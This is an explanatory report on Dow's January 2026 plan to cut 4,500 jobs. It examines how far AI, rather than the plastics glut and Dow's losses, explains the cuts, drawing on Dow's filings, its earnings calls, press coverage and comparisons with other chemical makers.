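# Dow's January 2026 job cuts and the part played by AI

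## What did Dow announce on 29 January 2026?

Dow is an American chemical company and one of the world's largest producers of plastics. On 29 January 2026 it said that it would cut about 4,500 jobs, roughly 13% of its workforce, as part of a programme called Transform to Outperform. The programme aimed to raise yearly earnings by at least $2 billion, and Dow (2026) wrote in its press release that it would do this "in part by utilizing AI and automation". Trade papers put AI in their headlines, but Dow had also just lost $2.4 billion in a year, in an industry with too many plants. Dow has not said how many of the 4,500 jobs AI accounts for, so that number has to be inferred, starting from what Dow committed to in January.

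### The company

Dow was founded in 1897 and is based in Midland, Michigan. It buys liquids that come from oil and natural gas, such as ethane and naphtha, and heats them in plants called crackers until their molecules break into smaller ones. The most important of these is ethylene, which is used to make polyethylene, the world's most common plastic.

The company has three segments. Packaging & Specialty Plastics runs the crackers and sells polyethylene and related plastics for food packaging, bottle caps, pipes and cable insulation. Its 2025 sales were $19,970 million, half of the company's total of $39,968 million (Dow, 2026). Industrial Intermediates & Infrastructure, with $11,163 million, sells chemicals that other manufacturers turn into other products, such as the ingredients of the foam in mattresses and car seats, as well as solvents and aircraft de-icing fluid. Performance Materials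 & Coatings, with $8,134 million, makes acrylic binders for house paint and silicones for electronics, buildings and cosmetics.

Dow had about 34,600 permanent full-time employees at the end of 2025 and ran 91 manufacturing sites in 29 countries, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About 49% of the employees worked in the United States and Canada, 30% in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India, 13% in Asia Pacific and 8% in Latin America. A cut of 4,500 jobs is about as large as Dow's workforce in Asia Pacific.

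### The decision and the announcement

Dow's board of directors approved the spending on severance, the pay and benefits for people who lose their jobs, on Monday 26 January, according to Dow's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). American listed companies file this type of notice with the securities regulator when something important happens between their regular reports. Dow filed its report on Thursday 29 January, the same day it issued the press release announcing the job cuts, published fourth-quarter results showing a loss of $1.5 billion, and held its usual call with stock analysts.

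Karen Carter, then chief operating officer, explained the programme on the call. (Carter has since become chief executive, as Fortune reported in 2026.) In the transcript, Dow's *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), the early steps fall under four heads:

- a simpler operating model, meaning the way the company divides up work and decisions, and here Carter placed the 4,500 job cuts;
- new ways of working, with automation and AI in the company's processes from end to end;
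- a more modern way of growing with customers;
- a lower cost base, with savings on raw materials and logistics.

Dow mentioned AI and automation together throughout its announcement, but they are different. Automation is any technology that does work people did before, such as a control system that closes a valve at a set pressure or a script that copies invoice totals into a ledger by fixed rules. Neither of these needs AI. For the purpose of Dow's job cuts, AI is software that learns from data how to do a task. The best-known kind is the language model, which can read a supplier's email, draft the answer and fill in the order form. If Dow closes a clerk's position because a new accounting system does the matching by fixed rules, the cut is due to automation without AI, but Dow's phrase covers it as well as cuts due to AI.

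The 4,500 figure counts only positions on Dow's own payroll, which Dow calls roles. Carter said on the call that the programme would also reduce "third-party roles and resources", meaning contractors and bought-in services, but gave no number for them. A year earlier, when Dow (2025) announced a $1 billion savings programme that included cutting about 1,500 roles, it put the reduction in direct costs at $500 million to $700 million, mostly in purchased services and contract labour. Without a comparable figure for 2026, the 4,500 is best read as a minimum for the number of people who would lose work under the programme.

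### The earnings target

Dow set the target in operating EBITDA. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Depreciation and amortization are yearly charges that spread the cost of plants, patents and similar assets over their useful lives. Dow's "operating" figure also excludes what it calls significant items, which are one-off gains and losses such as plant write-downs, lawsuits and severance.

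Dow states its goals in operating EBITDA, which excludes several large expenses. In 2025 its operating EBITDA was $3,256 million, although it made a net loss of $2,444 million under ordinary accounting rules. To calculate operating EBITDA, Dow started with its pre-tax loss of $2,511 million and added back $713 million of net interest and $2,220 million of significant items, which gave a profit of $422 million. It then added back $2,834 million of depreciation and amortization.

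Another $2 billion would raise that $3,256 million by about 61%. Dow expected two thirds of the increase, about $1.3 billion, to come from productivity improvements, which means doing the same work at lower cost, and one third from growth. The job cuts are part of the productivity improvements but are unlikely to account for all $1.3 billion. That would require saving almost $300,000 a year for each of the 4,500 roles, which is more than Dow is likely to save on pay and benefits alone. Savings on the contractors, raw materials and logistics that Carter mentioned presumably make up much of the rest.

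Dow published a timetable for the earnings and the cash it would have to spend to achieve them. The running total in the third column is the sum of the yearly steps, and the other figures are Dow's.

| Year | Operating EBITDA added | Running total above 2025 | Cash cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 million | $500 million | $800–1,000 million |
| 2027 | $1,200 million | $1,700 million | $300–500 million |
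| 2028 | $300 million | $2,000 million | none |

Under this plan, in 2026 the programme would cost Dow $300 million to $500 million more than it brought in. It would more than recover that shortfall in 2027, when most of the benefit would arrive, and from 2028 Dow would gain the full $2 billion a year at no further cost.

These gains were to come on top of those from the $1 billion programme of January 2025. Dow told analysts that the older programme had saved more than $400 million in 2025 and would save another $500 million or more in 2026. Jeff Tate, the chief financial officer, said the two programmes together would bring about $1 billion of benefit in 2026. Only about half of that comes from Transform to Outperform, so the total savings for 2026 don't show what its job cuts achieved.

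Outsiders will also find it hard to check the target from earnings alone. Operating EBITDA rises and falls with plastics prices, and it dropped by $2.2 billion between 2024 and 2025, more than the whole programme is supposed to add. A good or bad year in the market could hide the programme's effect completely. Carter promised quarterly updates on the value delivered, but Dow decides which gains to credit to the programme.

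### The one-time costs

The press release put the total one-time cost at $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion, the same range as the cash costs in the timetable. Of this, $600 million to $800 million was severance for the 4,500 roles, and $500 million to $700 million was "other one-time costs".

The severance averages roughly $133,000 to $178,000 a role, including related benefits, though the amount for a particular employee could differ. This average suggests that Dow expected to pay most of the people affected to leave, because companies do not normally need to budget severance for posts they leave empty when people retire or resign.

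Dow also listed costs in its securities filing under Item 2.05, which covers closures and layoffs. It gave the same $600 million to $800 million for severance, and a separate $70 million to $90 million "to implement the workforce reduction". This much smaller figure is easy to confuse with the $500 million to $700 million in the press release, which covers everything in the programme except severance.

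Dow did not explain how the two figures relate. If the implementation cost is part of the larger sum, as seems likely, about $430 million to $610 million is left for other purposes, which Dow did not itemise. One-off spending on new software, including AI, would probably come from that remainder, unless Dow treats it as part of its ordinary budget. The January documents do not show whether AI accounts for most of the money or hardly any.

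Dow expected to record the charges in 2026 and 2027 and to pay most of the cash in those years. It committed to amending the filing if the costs turned out to be materially different.

Dow treats severance as a significant item and excludes it from operating EBITDA. In 2025 it excluded $862 million for an earlier restructuring, which included both severance and asset write-downs. When Dow (2026) reported its second-quarter results in July, it also excluded the costs of the new programme, Transform to Outperform, from its operating earnings per share. Operating EBITDA therefore includes the wages saved after an employee leaves but not the severance paid. This is common practice, and Dow disclosed the costs, but the $2 billion target does not reflect up to $1.5 billion of spending.

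### What Dow left out

Dow gave the size and cost of the cuts but said little about where they would fall. It named no countries or sites and did not break down the 4,500 roles by function, so it was unclear how many would go in offices, laboratories or plants. It also did not publish a schedule of departures, though about 70% of the cash costs were due in 2026, which gives some hint of the timing.

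Dow had an ordinary reason not to publish a list of affected sites in January. It said it would involve local stakeholders and follow each country's consultation rules, and much of Europe legally requires employers to consult employees' representatives before deciding on large layoffs. The region that includes Europe has 30% of Dow's staff. Consultation rules are a weaker excuse for not breaking down the cuts by function, because a rough global split between office and plant jobs would not have singled out any one site.

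Dow left out the most important number, which is how many of the job cuts were linked to AI. Its description of the programme under Item 2.05 of its filing mentions a simpler operating model, lower costs and faster growth, but not AI. The phrase about AI and automation is in the press release, which Dow reproduced further down in the same filing. In *Dow to cut 4500 jobs in AI driven restructuring plan*, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that a company spokesperson declined to specify how many of the 4,500 cuts were directly related to Dow's investments in AI, or how Dow would deploy the technology. Sarah Young, who directs Dow's media relations, told the magazine by email that decisions on headcount would depend on "business need and the roles required going forward".

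## What did Dow say AI had to do with the job cuts?

Dow said AI was one of the ways it would carry out its programme, but in its January statements it never said that AI was the reason for the 4,500 job cuts. The difference is easy to miss because Dow announced the programme and the cuts together and mostly spoke about AI in general terms.

### The written announcements

Dow mentions AI only once in the press release, in the sentence about the $2 billion earnings target. It expected AI and automation to improve growth as well as productivity. Software that helps Dow set better prices or find new customers could add to earnings without any job cuts.

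Dow mentions the 4,500 roles further down, in a sentence about one-time costs, to explain the severance expense. It did not say how it arrived at the number. It described the programme as an "ongoing intensive, company-wide analysis", so in January it had probably not yet chosen all the positions it would cut, and it may not have known how many of them AI would replace.

Jim Fitterling, then chief executive, did not use the word AI in any of his written statements that day. In the press release he spoke of "leading-edge technologies" and of processes borrowed from other industries. He said the work would speed up Dow's existing response to a "prolonged trough", meaning a long low point in the business cycle. In two further quotes in the results release (Dow, 2026), he called the programme a "radical simplification" of the operating model and listed "the best available technologies" alongside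 reducing complexity and streamlining processes. He presumably counted AI among these technologies, but the phrase could also refer to other technology, such as a new accounting system.

Dow did not mention AI in Item 2.05 of the securities filing, where companies are supposed to describe the facts and circumstances that led to a layoff under American rules. This is only weak evidence that AI had little to do with the cuts, because Dow also left out its losses, the weak demand for its products and the oversupply of plastics, all of which almost certainly mattered.

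### The call with analysts

Fitterling described AI differently when he spoke to analysts that morning. He said that geopolitics, "rapid advances in AI and automation" and economic volatility called for new approaches, and that Dow had announced the programme for this reason (transcript in S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Dow Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026). The press release presents AI as a tool for raising earnings, while here it is a change in the outside world that Dow has to respond to. This passage is the closest Dow came to giving AI as a reason for its actions, but Fitterling listed AI with other pressures and was explaining the whole programme rather than the job cuts.

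Carter, the chief operating officer, discussed the job cuts and AI separately. She covered the 4,500 roles first, as part of the simpler operating model, and mentioned automation and AI only when she described the new ways of working that Dow would "also" adopt. Dow would use automation and AI to streamline whole processes, such as the steps from a customer's order to the final payment.

Carter mostly explained the cuts themselves in terms of changes that Dow could make without AI. She said that Dow's expectations for "where and how work gets done" would evolve, and that it would put the right roles in the right areas, closer to where its customers were investing. "Where" suggests that Dow meant to move some work elsewhere, while "how" could refer to AI or to fewer approvals and meetings.

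Later in the call, Matthew DeYoe of Bank of America asked where investors would see evidence of the savings, and Fitterling invited Carter to explain how the programme differed from earlier ones. Carter cited its scale and speed, a dedicated team and stricter accountability. She also said that Dow was looking at "the management layers to reduce bureaucracy and complexity". A company can cut many well-paid jobs by removing a layer of management, without any new software. Carter did not mention AI in this answer, though one would expect her to if AI had been the main thing that made 4,500 cuts possible.

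### Frank Mitsch's question

Of the eleven analysts who asked questions, only Frank Mitsch of Fermium Research asked how AI fitted into the programme. Mitsch also asked whether Dow was becoming confident that AI could help achieve the productivity savings, and whether its spending on AI had brought a return yet. No one asked how many of the job cuts were due to AI.

Fitterling began by saying "it's not all AI". He said Dow would simplify its work processes from end to end. Earlier savings efforts had cut what Dow paid to outside firms, while this one would remove steps from the work and automate tasks that people did by hand or passed from one to another. He said AI would offer "a lot of possibilities" for this, partly because Dow had already spent money on its data and computer systems. He gave examples ranging from legal research to plant maintenance and called the savings "real numbers",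 but he did not give the numbers or say how much Dow was spending on AI.

Fitterling said "it's not all AI" in answer to a question about the programme's savings, not about jobs, and the words literally rule out only a share of 100%. But Mitsch had given him an easy opportunity to present the programme to investors as an AI success, and he began by playing AI down. That counts somewhat against the suspicion of AI-washing, the practice of crediting AI with job cuts that have other causes.

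The rest of Fitterling's answer suggests that AI was more important. Employees do much of the work he wanted to take out or automate, so Dow would need fewer of them if it succeeded. He said that many departments were already using AI, but he spoke about its use in these processes mostly in the future tense. So if the 4,500 figure depended on AI at all, it depended partly on what Dow expected AI to do later.

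### The refusal to give a number

Chemical Processing asked about AI more directly than the analysts had, but Dow spokesperson Sarah Young declined to say how many of the cuts were related to it. In her email to the magazine, she wrote about "removing complexity, reducing bureaucracy and breaking down silos", much the same reasons Carter had given on the call.

Young gave "business need" as the basis for headcount decisions, a term broad enough to cover almost any cause. It would cover cutting a clerk because AI had taken over matching invoices, but also cutting technicians because their plant had closed for lack of orders, which would have nothing to do with AI.

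Dow may have had an estimate of AI's share of the cuts and kept it private, but it is quite plausible that it had none. If a team of ten shrinks to eight after a reorganisation, a fall in orders and the arrival of a new AI tool, no accounting rule determines how much of the reduction to attribute to each, and Dow had no obligation to work it out. It could still have given a rough range or said whether AI's share was large or small, but it did neither.

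### How the press told the story

Reuters and the Associated Press explained the cuts quite differently. Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026) opened with the job cuts, the profit target and a revenue forecast that fell short of expectations. It first mentioned AI in the third paragraph, as a way to lower costs. The Associated Press' *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs as emphasis shifts to AI* (2026) opened with Dow's growing emphasis on AI and automation. It mentioned that Dow was simplifying its operations and had announced earlier cuts and plant closures, but not that Dow was losing money or that demand was weak.

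The Associated Press also wrote that Pinterest, "like Dow", had said it was cutting jobs partly because of its increased use of AI. Dow had not said this. It had used "in part" to describe how it would reach the earnings target, and the AP applied the phrase to the job cuts.

Other outlets changed the connection in their headlines, some more than others:

- Majid, in *Dow cuts 4,500 jobs as automation and AI expand*, for the trade magazine The Chemical Engineer, put the two developments side by side and left readers to infer that one caused the other.
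- Xinhua's *U.S. chemicals giant Dow to cut 4,500 jobs in shift toward AI* (2026) turned AI into the aim of the restructuring. For Dow the aim was higher earnings.
- Polimerica's *Dow to cut costs and jobs through AI and automation* (2026) made AI the means of cutting jobs, although the article underneath kept "in part" and correctly tied it to earnings.

Chemical Processing made a similar change in the body of its article. It said the programme would use AI to drive growth, and reported Fitterling as saying that "the AI initiative" would help Dow through the downturn. In the press release, Fitterling said this about Transform to Outperform as a whole and did not use the word AI. But the article also reported that Dow refused to give a number, so an attentive reader could tell that AI's share of the cuts was unknown.

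Some trade press coverage stayed closer to what Dow had said. European Rubber Journal's *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs under ‘transformation programme’* left AI out of the headline and kept Dow's phrase "in part" in the text. Manufacturing Dive described AI as part of Carter's "new ways of working" and did not present it as the cause of the cuts.

Several of these stories name AI in their headlines, but they add little evidence about why Dow cut the jobs, because they draw on the same announcement and the same call. The way Dow presented the news may have contributed to the confusion. The press release about the programme mentioned AI in the first paragraph and the downturn only in a quotation near the end. Dow reported the $1.5 billion loss in a separate release.

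### Two readings of Dow's words

One can reasonably argue that Dow did attribute job cuts to AI. Dow mentioned AI in the first paragraph of its announcement, in a sentence that named no means other than AI and automation. It expected two thirds of the extra earnings to come from productivity, which includes the job cuts. Carter said that AI and automation would lower costs "across the entire organization", and most of the cost of office work is people's pay. Fitterling described using AI to remove steps from that work. On this reading, Dow didn't need to say that AI would replace employees because the plan implied it.

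The evidence that AI played a smaller part comes from what Dow's managers said about the jobs specifically. Carter attributed the 4,500 cuts to a simpler operating model, then introduced AI as something Dow would "also" do. She talked about management layers, and Young talked about bureaucracy and silos. When an analyst raised AI, Fitterling immediately said its part was limited. Dow also nearly always mentioned AI together with automation, so some of what sounds like AI could be ordinary rule-based software. On this reading, AI is one item in a long list, and the press singled it out because it was the most newsworthy.

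The second reading is the better account of the job cuts because it relies on what Dow said directly about them. The first is right that AI was a real part of the programme and that Dow expected it to save labour. Dow's statements are consistent with AI accounting for a few dozen of the 4,500 job cuts or for well over a thousand.

### Has Dow given a number since?

Dow had still not given a number when it reported its second-quarter results on 23 July 2026, and its release did not mention AI. On the call with analysts, reproduced in Benzinga's *Dow Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026), Carter said Dow had carried out about 55% of the role reductions. Neither she nor Tate, the chief financial officer, talked about AI, and Mitsch, who was on the call again, asked about plastics earnings instead. Carter did mention digital tools for pricing and planning demand, which may or may not use AI, but she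 counted them towards growth.

A week later Carter told Fortune that the programme was about "changing the work before we change the workforce". That could describe a company that hands tasks to AI and then cuts the jobs, or one that stops doing unnecessary work. Blum (2026), in *Dow's new CEO is 'blessed to be stressed'*, attributed the cuts to Dow's losses and the industry's downturn, and said separately that Dow was relying more on AI and automation.

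Tate told analysts that Dow would start reporting in its quarterly and annual filings how the programme was changing its headcount. Those figures will make it easier to follow how many people have left and when, but Tate did not offer to break them down by cause.

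## How bad was business for Dow and other chemical makers?

Dow made a profit of $1.2 billion in 2024 and lost $2.4 billion in 2025, even though it sold about the same amount of product in both years. The main problem was that chemical companies around the world had built more plants than their customers needed, so the price of plastics fell faster than the cost of making them. Dow announced job cuts twice during 2025 without mentioning AI, after several earlier rounds of cuts. It therefore had reasons to shrink its workforce in January 2026 whether or not AI could do any of the work.

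### How a glut squeezes a chemical company

A large cracker costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a company has to commit to one long before it knows how much plastic people will want. Many companies chose to build in the United States because ethane was cheap there. Fracking had released huge amounts of it from shale, along with natural gas. *In the wake of a petrochemical boom, companies now plan layoffs* (Gibbons, 2026) reported that companies had built three new American ethane crackers in a decade, restarted an idle plant in Louisiana and completed at least 61 expansions elsewhere.

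Chinese companies were building too, and then China's economy slowed. Trey Cowan, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, told Gibbons that China tends to be the "swing consumer" of polyethylene. When Chinese factories buy less from abroad, producers elsewhere have to find other customers for large amounts of plastic.

Polyethylene of a given grade is much the same whoever makes it, so the owner of a new plant wins customers by charging less. Older producers have to match the price or lose the sale. Suppose one of them sells polyethylene for $1,000 a tonne. It spends $800 on raw materials and energy and $150 on wages, maintenance and other fixed costs, which leaves a profit of $50 a tonne. If the price falls by 10%, to $900, it loses $50 a tonne, even though it makes and sells as much as before.

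The owner would lose even more by stopping the plant, because the owner would still have to pay most of the $150. So the plant keeps running and the glut continues. Owners usually close a plant only when they stop believing prices will recover, or when it needs expensive repairs.

Dow's prices fell by 7% in 2025 and its volume was flat, according to its fourth-quarter release. Sales fell by $3.0 billion, but production costs fell by only $0.9 billion. For every $100 of sales, Dow had $10.70 left after production costs in 2024 and $6.30 in 2025. That money had to cover research, sales staff, administration and interest.

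In the first quarter of 2025, Dow sold 2% more than a year earlier, its sixth straight quarter of year-over-year growth, but its prices were 3% lower and it paid more for energy and raw materials. Its operating profit after depreciation fell from $674 million to $230 million, according to Dow's *Launches Action Plan to Further Reduce Spending, Right-Size Capacity* (2025).

Dow helped create the glut. It started up a cracker in Freeport, Texas, in 2017 and a large new polyethylene unit there in 2025, and it plans another cracker in Alberta, Canada. Each project can make sense by itself, because a new low-cost plant can stay profitable while it forces older ones to close, but together the industry's new plants lower the price for everyone. When Dow (2025) reported its second-quarter results in July, Jim Fitterling, then chief executive, blamed newer competitors for "exporting to various regions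 at anti-competitive economics". Both explanations are probably right, since a producer with too much plastic and a weak home market will export it cheaply.

Dow's plants stayed busy through the downturn. Chief operating officer Karen Carter told analysts in the January call, transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, that in 2025 the company set an annual record for ethylene production for the third year running. Dow had roughly as much to make and sell as before but less money to pay for the work, so to manage with 4,500 fewer people it would have to drop some tasks, combine jobs, move work elsewhere, or use software. The downturn can explain why Dow wanted to save money, and AI could still be one of the ways it did so.

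### Why European plants suffer more

Most American crackers make ethylene from ethane, while most European ones use naphtha, a liquid refined from crude oil. Ethane usually costs much less per ton of ethylene produced. Naphtha also yields propylene and other chemicals that the owner can sell, but in recent years those sales have seldom made up the difference.

The plant in the example above could be a European one that uses naphtha. An American competitor might spend only $500 a tonne on ethane and energy, and the same $150 on everything else. At a price of $900, it would earn $250 a tonne while the European plant lost $50.

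Chemical companies use a cost curve to rank the world's plants from cheapest to most expensive. More than 75% of Dow's cracking capacity was in the cheapest quarter, according to Carter in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Dow Inc. FQ3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Carter expected this share to rise to about 80% once Dow closed its cracker in Böhlen, Germany.

The advantage shrinks when oil is cheap, because naphtha then costs less. Producers in Europe and Asia can lower their prices, while American producers still pay about the same for ethane. Fitterling told analysts in January that oil prices had been low and that higher ones were generally better for Dow (S&P Global Market Intelligence). This helps explain why Dow made much less money from plastics even though it owned some of the world's lowest-cost crackers.

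Exports were another weak point. Fitterling said on the same call that Dow's plastics segment exports between 30% and 40% of what it makes in North America. Michael Sison, the Wells Fargo analyst who had asked about exports, said margins on exported polyethylene were zero in most cases.

Besides their problems with naphtha, European producers face rising production costs, weak demand and strict environmental rules, according to Inspectioneering's *Dow to close three European chemical plants cut 800 jobs* (2025). They must also compete with growing imports. In October 2025, chief financial officer Jeff Tate said he expected Asian exporters to send more chemicals to Europe and nearby regions because of new US duties. Fitterling complained in January that a 13% tax refund had allowed Chinese companies to export goods they could not otherwise sell at a competitive price. China was about to end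 the refund for some products.

Companies had begun to close plants, but slowly. In October, Fitterling counted 9.3 million tonnes of yearly ethylene capacity that owners had agreed to shut: 4.4 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 4.9 million in Asia Pacific. He said people in the industry were speculating about another 13 million tonnes (S&P Global Market Intelligence). Together, all these closures would remove close to 10% of the world's capacity and perhaps 20% of Europe's. By January, Fitterling had seen more firm announcements but nothing substantial from China, where the government was trying to curb ruinous competition between manufacturers. Dow benefits if investors believe the glut will end, but judging by its own figures, that would take years.

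### Dow's results in 2024 and 2025

The table below combines figures from Dow's quarterly releases, including the third-quarter release (Dow, 2025). Amounts are in millions of dollars. Unlike the net result, operating EBITDA leaves out one-off items.

| Period | Sales | Net result | Operating EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 10,765 | 538 | 1,394 |
| Q2 2024 | 10,915 | 458 | 1,501 |
| Q3 2024 | 10,879 | 240 | 1,382 |
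| Q4 2024 | 10,405 | –35 | 1,205 |
| **2024** | **42,964** | **1,201** | **5,482** |
| Q1 2025 | 10,431 | –290 | 944 |
| Q2 2025 | 10,104 | –801 | 703 |
| Q3 2025 | 9,973 | 124 | 868 |
| Q4 2025 | 9,460 | –1,477 | 741 |
| **2025** | **39,968** | **–2,444** | **3,256** |

Dow's operating EBITDA was lower in its best quarter of 2025 than in its worst quarter of 2024. Operating EBITDA is a better guide to how the business was doing than the net result, which varied more because of one-off items. Dow made a small profit in the third quarter of 2025 because of favourable tax adjustments and the sale of its half of DowAksa, a joint venture. Without such items, it would have lost money in that quarter as well.

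Dow's fourth-quarter loss of $1,477 million included $1,400 million of one-off items before tax, so it makes the quarter look worse than it was. Dow wrote off $690 million of goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business beyond the value of its plants and other assets, because it now expected less from its polyurethanes and construction chemicals. It also wrote down plants in Latin America by $303 million and recorded a $323 million charge for ending some pension plans. None of these charges took cash out of the company that quarter. The pension charge has little to do with the glut, but the write-downs are bad news because Dow was admitting that these businesses would probably earn less in future.

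Dow lost $291 million before tax in 2025, excluding one-off items, after making $1,977 million on the same basis in 2024 (Dow). The underlying result was therefore almost $2.3 billion worse than the year before, and accounting charges made the total loss much larger than $291 million.

Dow's loss for 2025 may also be given as $2,623 million, which is the loss that belonged to Dow's own shareholders. It is larger than the $2,444 million loss for the whole company because some Dow subsidiaries made a profit, and part of that profit belonged to outside investors.

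Plastics accounted for about 70% of the drop in operating EBITDA. The Packaging & Specialty Plastics segment earned $2,266 million in 2025, down from $3,856 million, but it remained Dow's largest source of earnings. Industrial Intermediates & Infrastructure had a larger percentage drop, from $724 million to $61 million. High mortgage rates had held back housing, an important market for that segment. Performance Materials & Coatings, whose products are more specialised, fell only slightly, from $1,094 million to $1,046 million.

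A 7% drop in prices cost Dow about $3 billion in sales. Cutting office jobs alone could not have made up for that, because Dow's entire spending on research, selling and administration was $2.1 billion.

Dow was also spending more cash than it took in. Its operations brought in $1,062 million in 2025, of which about $450 million was customers' advance payments under long-term supply agreements, according to JPMorgan analyst Jeff Zekauskas. Dow spent $2,479 million on plants and equipment and paid $1,490 million in dividends. That left a gap of about $2.9 billion, almost exactly what Dow raised that year by selling a stake in its Gulf Coast infrastructure, including pipelines, a source of cash it could not use to pay dividends every year.

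Dow was not close to bankruptcy. At the end of 2025 it had $3.8 billion in cash, and Tate said it had about $14 billion of available funds and no large debt to repay until 2029. It wanted to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which lets it borrow more cheaply. Dow was under strong pressure to cut costs, but it had some choice about how and how quickly to do so.

### What Dow did before it cited AI

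Dow took several large steps to save or raise money in the year before it announced the 4,500 job cuts:

- **January 2025:** It began a programme to save $1 billion a year, which included cutting about 1,500 jobs. Dow blamed a slower economic recovery than it had expected.
- **April 2025:** It delayed construction of the Alberta cracker until the market improved. This reduced its planned investment for the year from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion (Dow).
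- **May 2025:** It expected to complete the first part of the infrastructure sale to the investment firm Macquarie. Macquarie eventually bought 49% for about $3 billion.
- **Early July 2025:** It announced that it would close three European plants, which would affect about 800 jobs.
- **Late July 2025:** It halved its quarterly dividend to 35 cents a share. Dow (2025) gave the "prolonged industry downturn" as the reason.

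The three European plants are the cracker in Böhlen, Germany; a plant in Schkopau, Germany, that makes chlorine and vinyl products; and one in Barry, Wales, that makes raw materials for silicones. Dow (2025) planned to close Barry in mid-2026 and the German plants at the end of 2027. It called them "higher-cost, energy-intensive assets" and expected the closures and related measures to add about $200 million a year to operating EBITDA by 2029. Some of the 800 job cuts came from corporate and other changes outside these plants.

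Dow also sold two smaller businesses for about $250 million in total and closed a plant in Freeport that had about 20% of North America's capacity to make propylene oxide, an ingredient of polyurethane foam. On the day it announced the 4,500 job cuts, Dow said the first phase of the Alberta project would start up in late 2029, two years later than originally planned.

Some of these measures were hard to repeat. Dow could sell the 49% stake only once, and delaying a cracker saves money for a while but does not make the existing plants more profitable. Job cuts, by contrast, lower costs every year afterward. After another year of falling prices, a larger round of cuts would have been an obvious next step even for a company with no interest in AI.

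AI does not appear in the announcements of the 1,500 or the 800 job cuts. Fitterling said in January 2026 that a lot of the savings in 2025 came from lower manufacturing costs, while margins were shrinking (S&P Global Market Intelligence).

Dow's workforce fell by about 1,400 during 2025, from about 36,000 to 34,600. That is close to the 1,500 jobs in its first round of planned cuts, although ordinary hiring and departures also affect the total. Most of the plant closures were still to come. If the three rounds of cuts do not overlap, Dow announced 6,800 job cuts within a year, or about 19% of its workforce at the start of 2025.

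### Earlier rounds of job cuts

Dow also cut jobs when business was better. In 2016, when it was called Dow Chemical, it was taking full control of Dow Corning, a silicones maker it had owned jointly with Corning. The two companies had overlapping staff and plants, and Dow expected to save $400 million a year by combining them, according to Fortune's *Dow Chemical to Cut 2,500 Jobs as Part of Dow Corning Deal* (2016).

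In 2020, after the pandemic reduced sales of materials for cars and buildings, the magazine Chemistry World reported that Dow would cut more than 2,000 jobs, or 6% of its workforce, and close some uncompetitive plants. Dow described a 6% cut in workforce costs, which could mean cutting less than 6% of jobs if they were well paid, or more if they were badly paid.

In January 2023 Dow planned to save $1 billion within the year and expected half of that to come from lasting changes, such as cutting about 2,000 jobs and closing plants (Dow, 2023). In *Dow to cut jobs, close plants in latest cost saving drive* (Davis, 2023), Fitterling cited an uncertain economy and "challenging energy markets, particularly in Europe". Dow was profitable at the time, having just made $613 million in a single quarter, according to CBS News' *Dow is cutting about 2,000 jobs, or 5% of workforce*.

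The table below lists these rounds with the more recent ones. The percentages for 2025 are based on a workforce of 36,000.

| Announced | Jobs | Share of workforce | Main reason Dow gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 2,500 | 4% | Takeover of Dow Corning |
| July 2020 | More than 2,000 | 6% | Staying competitive during the recovery from the pandemic |
| January 2023 | 2,000 | 5% | Uncertain economy and European energy markets |
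| January 2025 | 1,500 | 4% | Slow economic recovery |
| July 2025 | 800 | 2% | High costs and weak demand in Europe |
| January 2026 | 4,500 | 13% | Simpler operating model, as part of a programme that also uses AI |

Dow has often cut around 2,000 jobs at a time, for reasons as different as a takeover and a pandemic. The January 2026 cut was more than twice as large as any of those cuts as a share of the workforce, so Dow's history of job cuts does not fully explain it.

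The severity of the downturn could explain much of the difference. Dow cut 5% of its jobs in 2023, when it was making money, so it might well cut far more after a year of heavy losses. It had also set a higher savings target. But AI and automation may have made Dow's managers more confident that the company could run with far fewer people, and the table does not show how much each factor contributed.

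The earlier rounds of cuts are also an imperfect picture of Dow without AI. Fitterling said Dow had invested in digital capabilities and IT with some of the money from the $1 billion programme that preceded the 2025 one. Those cuts may have helped pay for the data systems that Dow now wants to use with AI.

### Job cuts at other chemical makers

Several other chemical companies were also cutting jobs, as would be expected if the downturn was the main cause of Dow's cuts. Evonik, a German maker of specialty chemicals, said in June 2026 that it would cut 3,200 jobs, about 10% of its workforce, by 2029 (Digital Journal, *German chemical company to cut 3,200 jobs as crisis worsens*, 2026). Westlake, an American producer of PVC and other plastics, announced in December 2025 that it would close plants in Mississippi and Louisiana. Eastman, another American company, was reducing its workforce, according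 to Gibbons.

| Company | What it announced | Period | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 4,500 jobs, 13% of workforce | Mostly 2026 and 2027 | Simpler operating model and lower costs; AI and automation among the means |
| Evonik | 3,200 jobs, about 10% of workforce | By 2029 | Worsening crisis |
| Westlake | Closure of a PVC plant in Mississippi and of plants in Louisiana that made vinyl chloride, chlorine products and styrene | Announced December 2025 | Too much capacity worldwide and unprofitable exports |

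Evonik is the most useful comparison because it is about the same size as Dow, with roughly 32,000 employees if the 3,200 jobs it planned to cut are about 10% of its workforce. It faced the same downturn and planned to cut nearly as large a share of its jobs as Dow, so market conditions could plausibly account for most of Dow's cut.

But Evonik gave itself more time. Its 10% cut by 2029 works out at roughly 3% a year, while Dow expected to record the costs of its 13% cut within two years and had already made more than half of the cuts by July 2026. Evonik also sells more specialised chemicals and is based in Germany, where energy is expensive and large layoffs take longer. One would expect its European operations to need deeper cuts than Dow's American plants, which run on cheap ethane. Dow nevertheless planned to cut a larger share, and faster, which is some evidence that more than the downturn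 was involved. The other factor need not be AI, since Dow also wanted to remove layers of management.

The cause is clearer in Westlake's case, but the case is less useful for explaining the size of Dow's cut. Westlake's chief executive, Jean-Marc Gilson, told analysts that worldwide overcapacity had lowered export prices and made some of the company's more expensive plants unprofitable (Gibbons). When a plant closes for this reason, jobs are lost because production stops. This resembles Dow's European closures of 2025 more than the 4,500 job cuts of 2026, which Dow intended to make across the whole company while most of its plants kept running.

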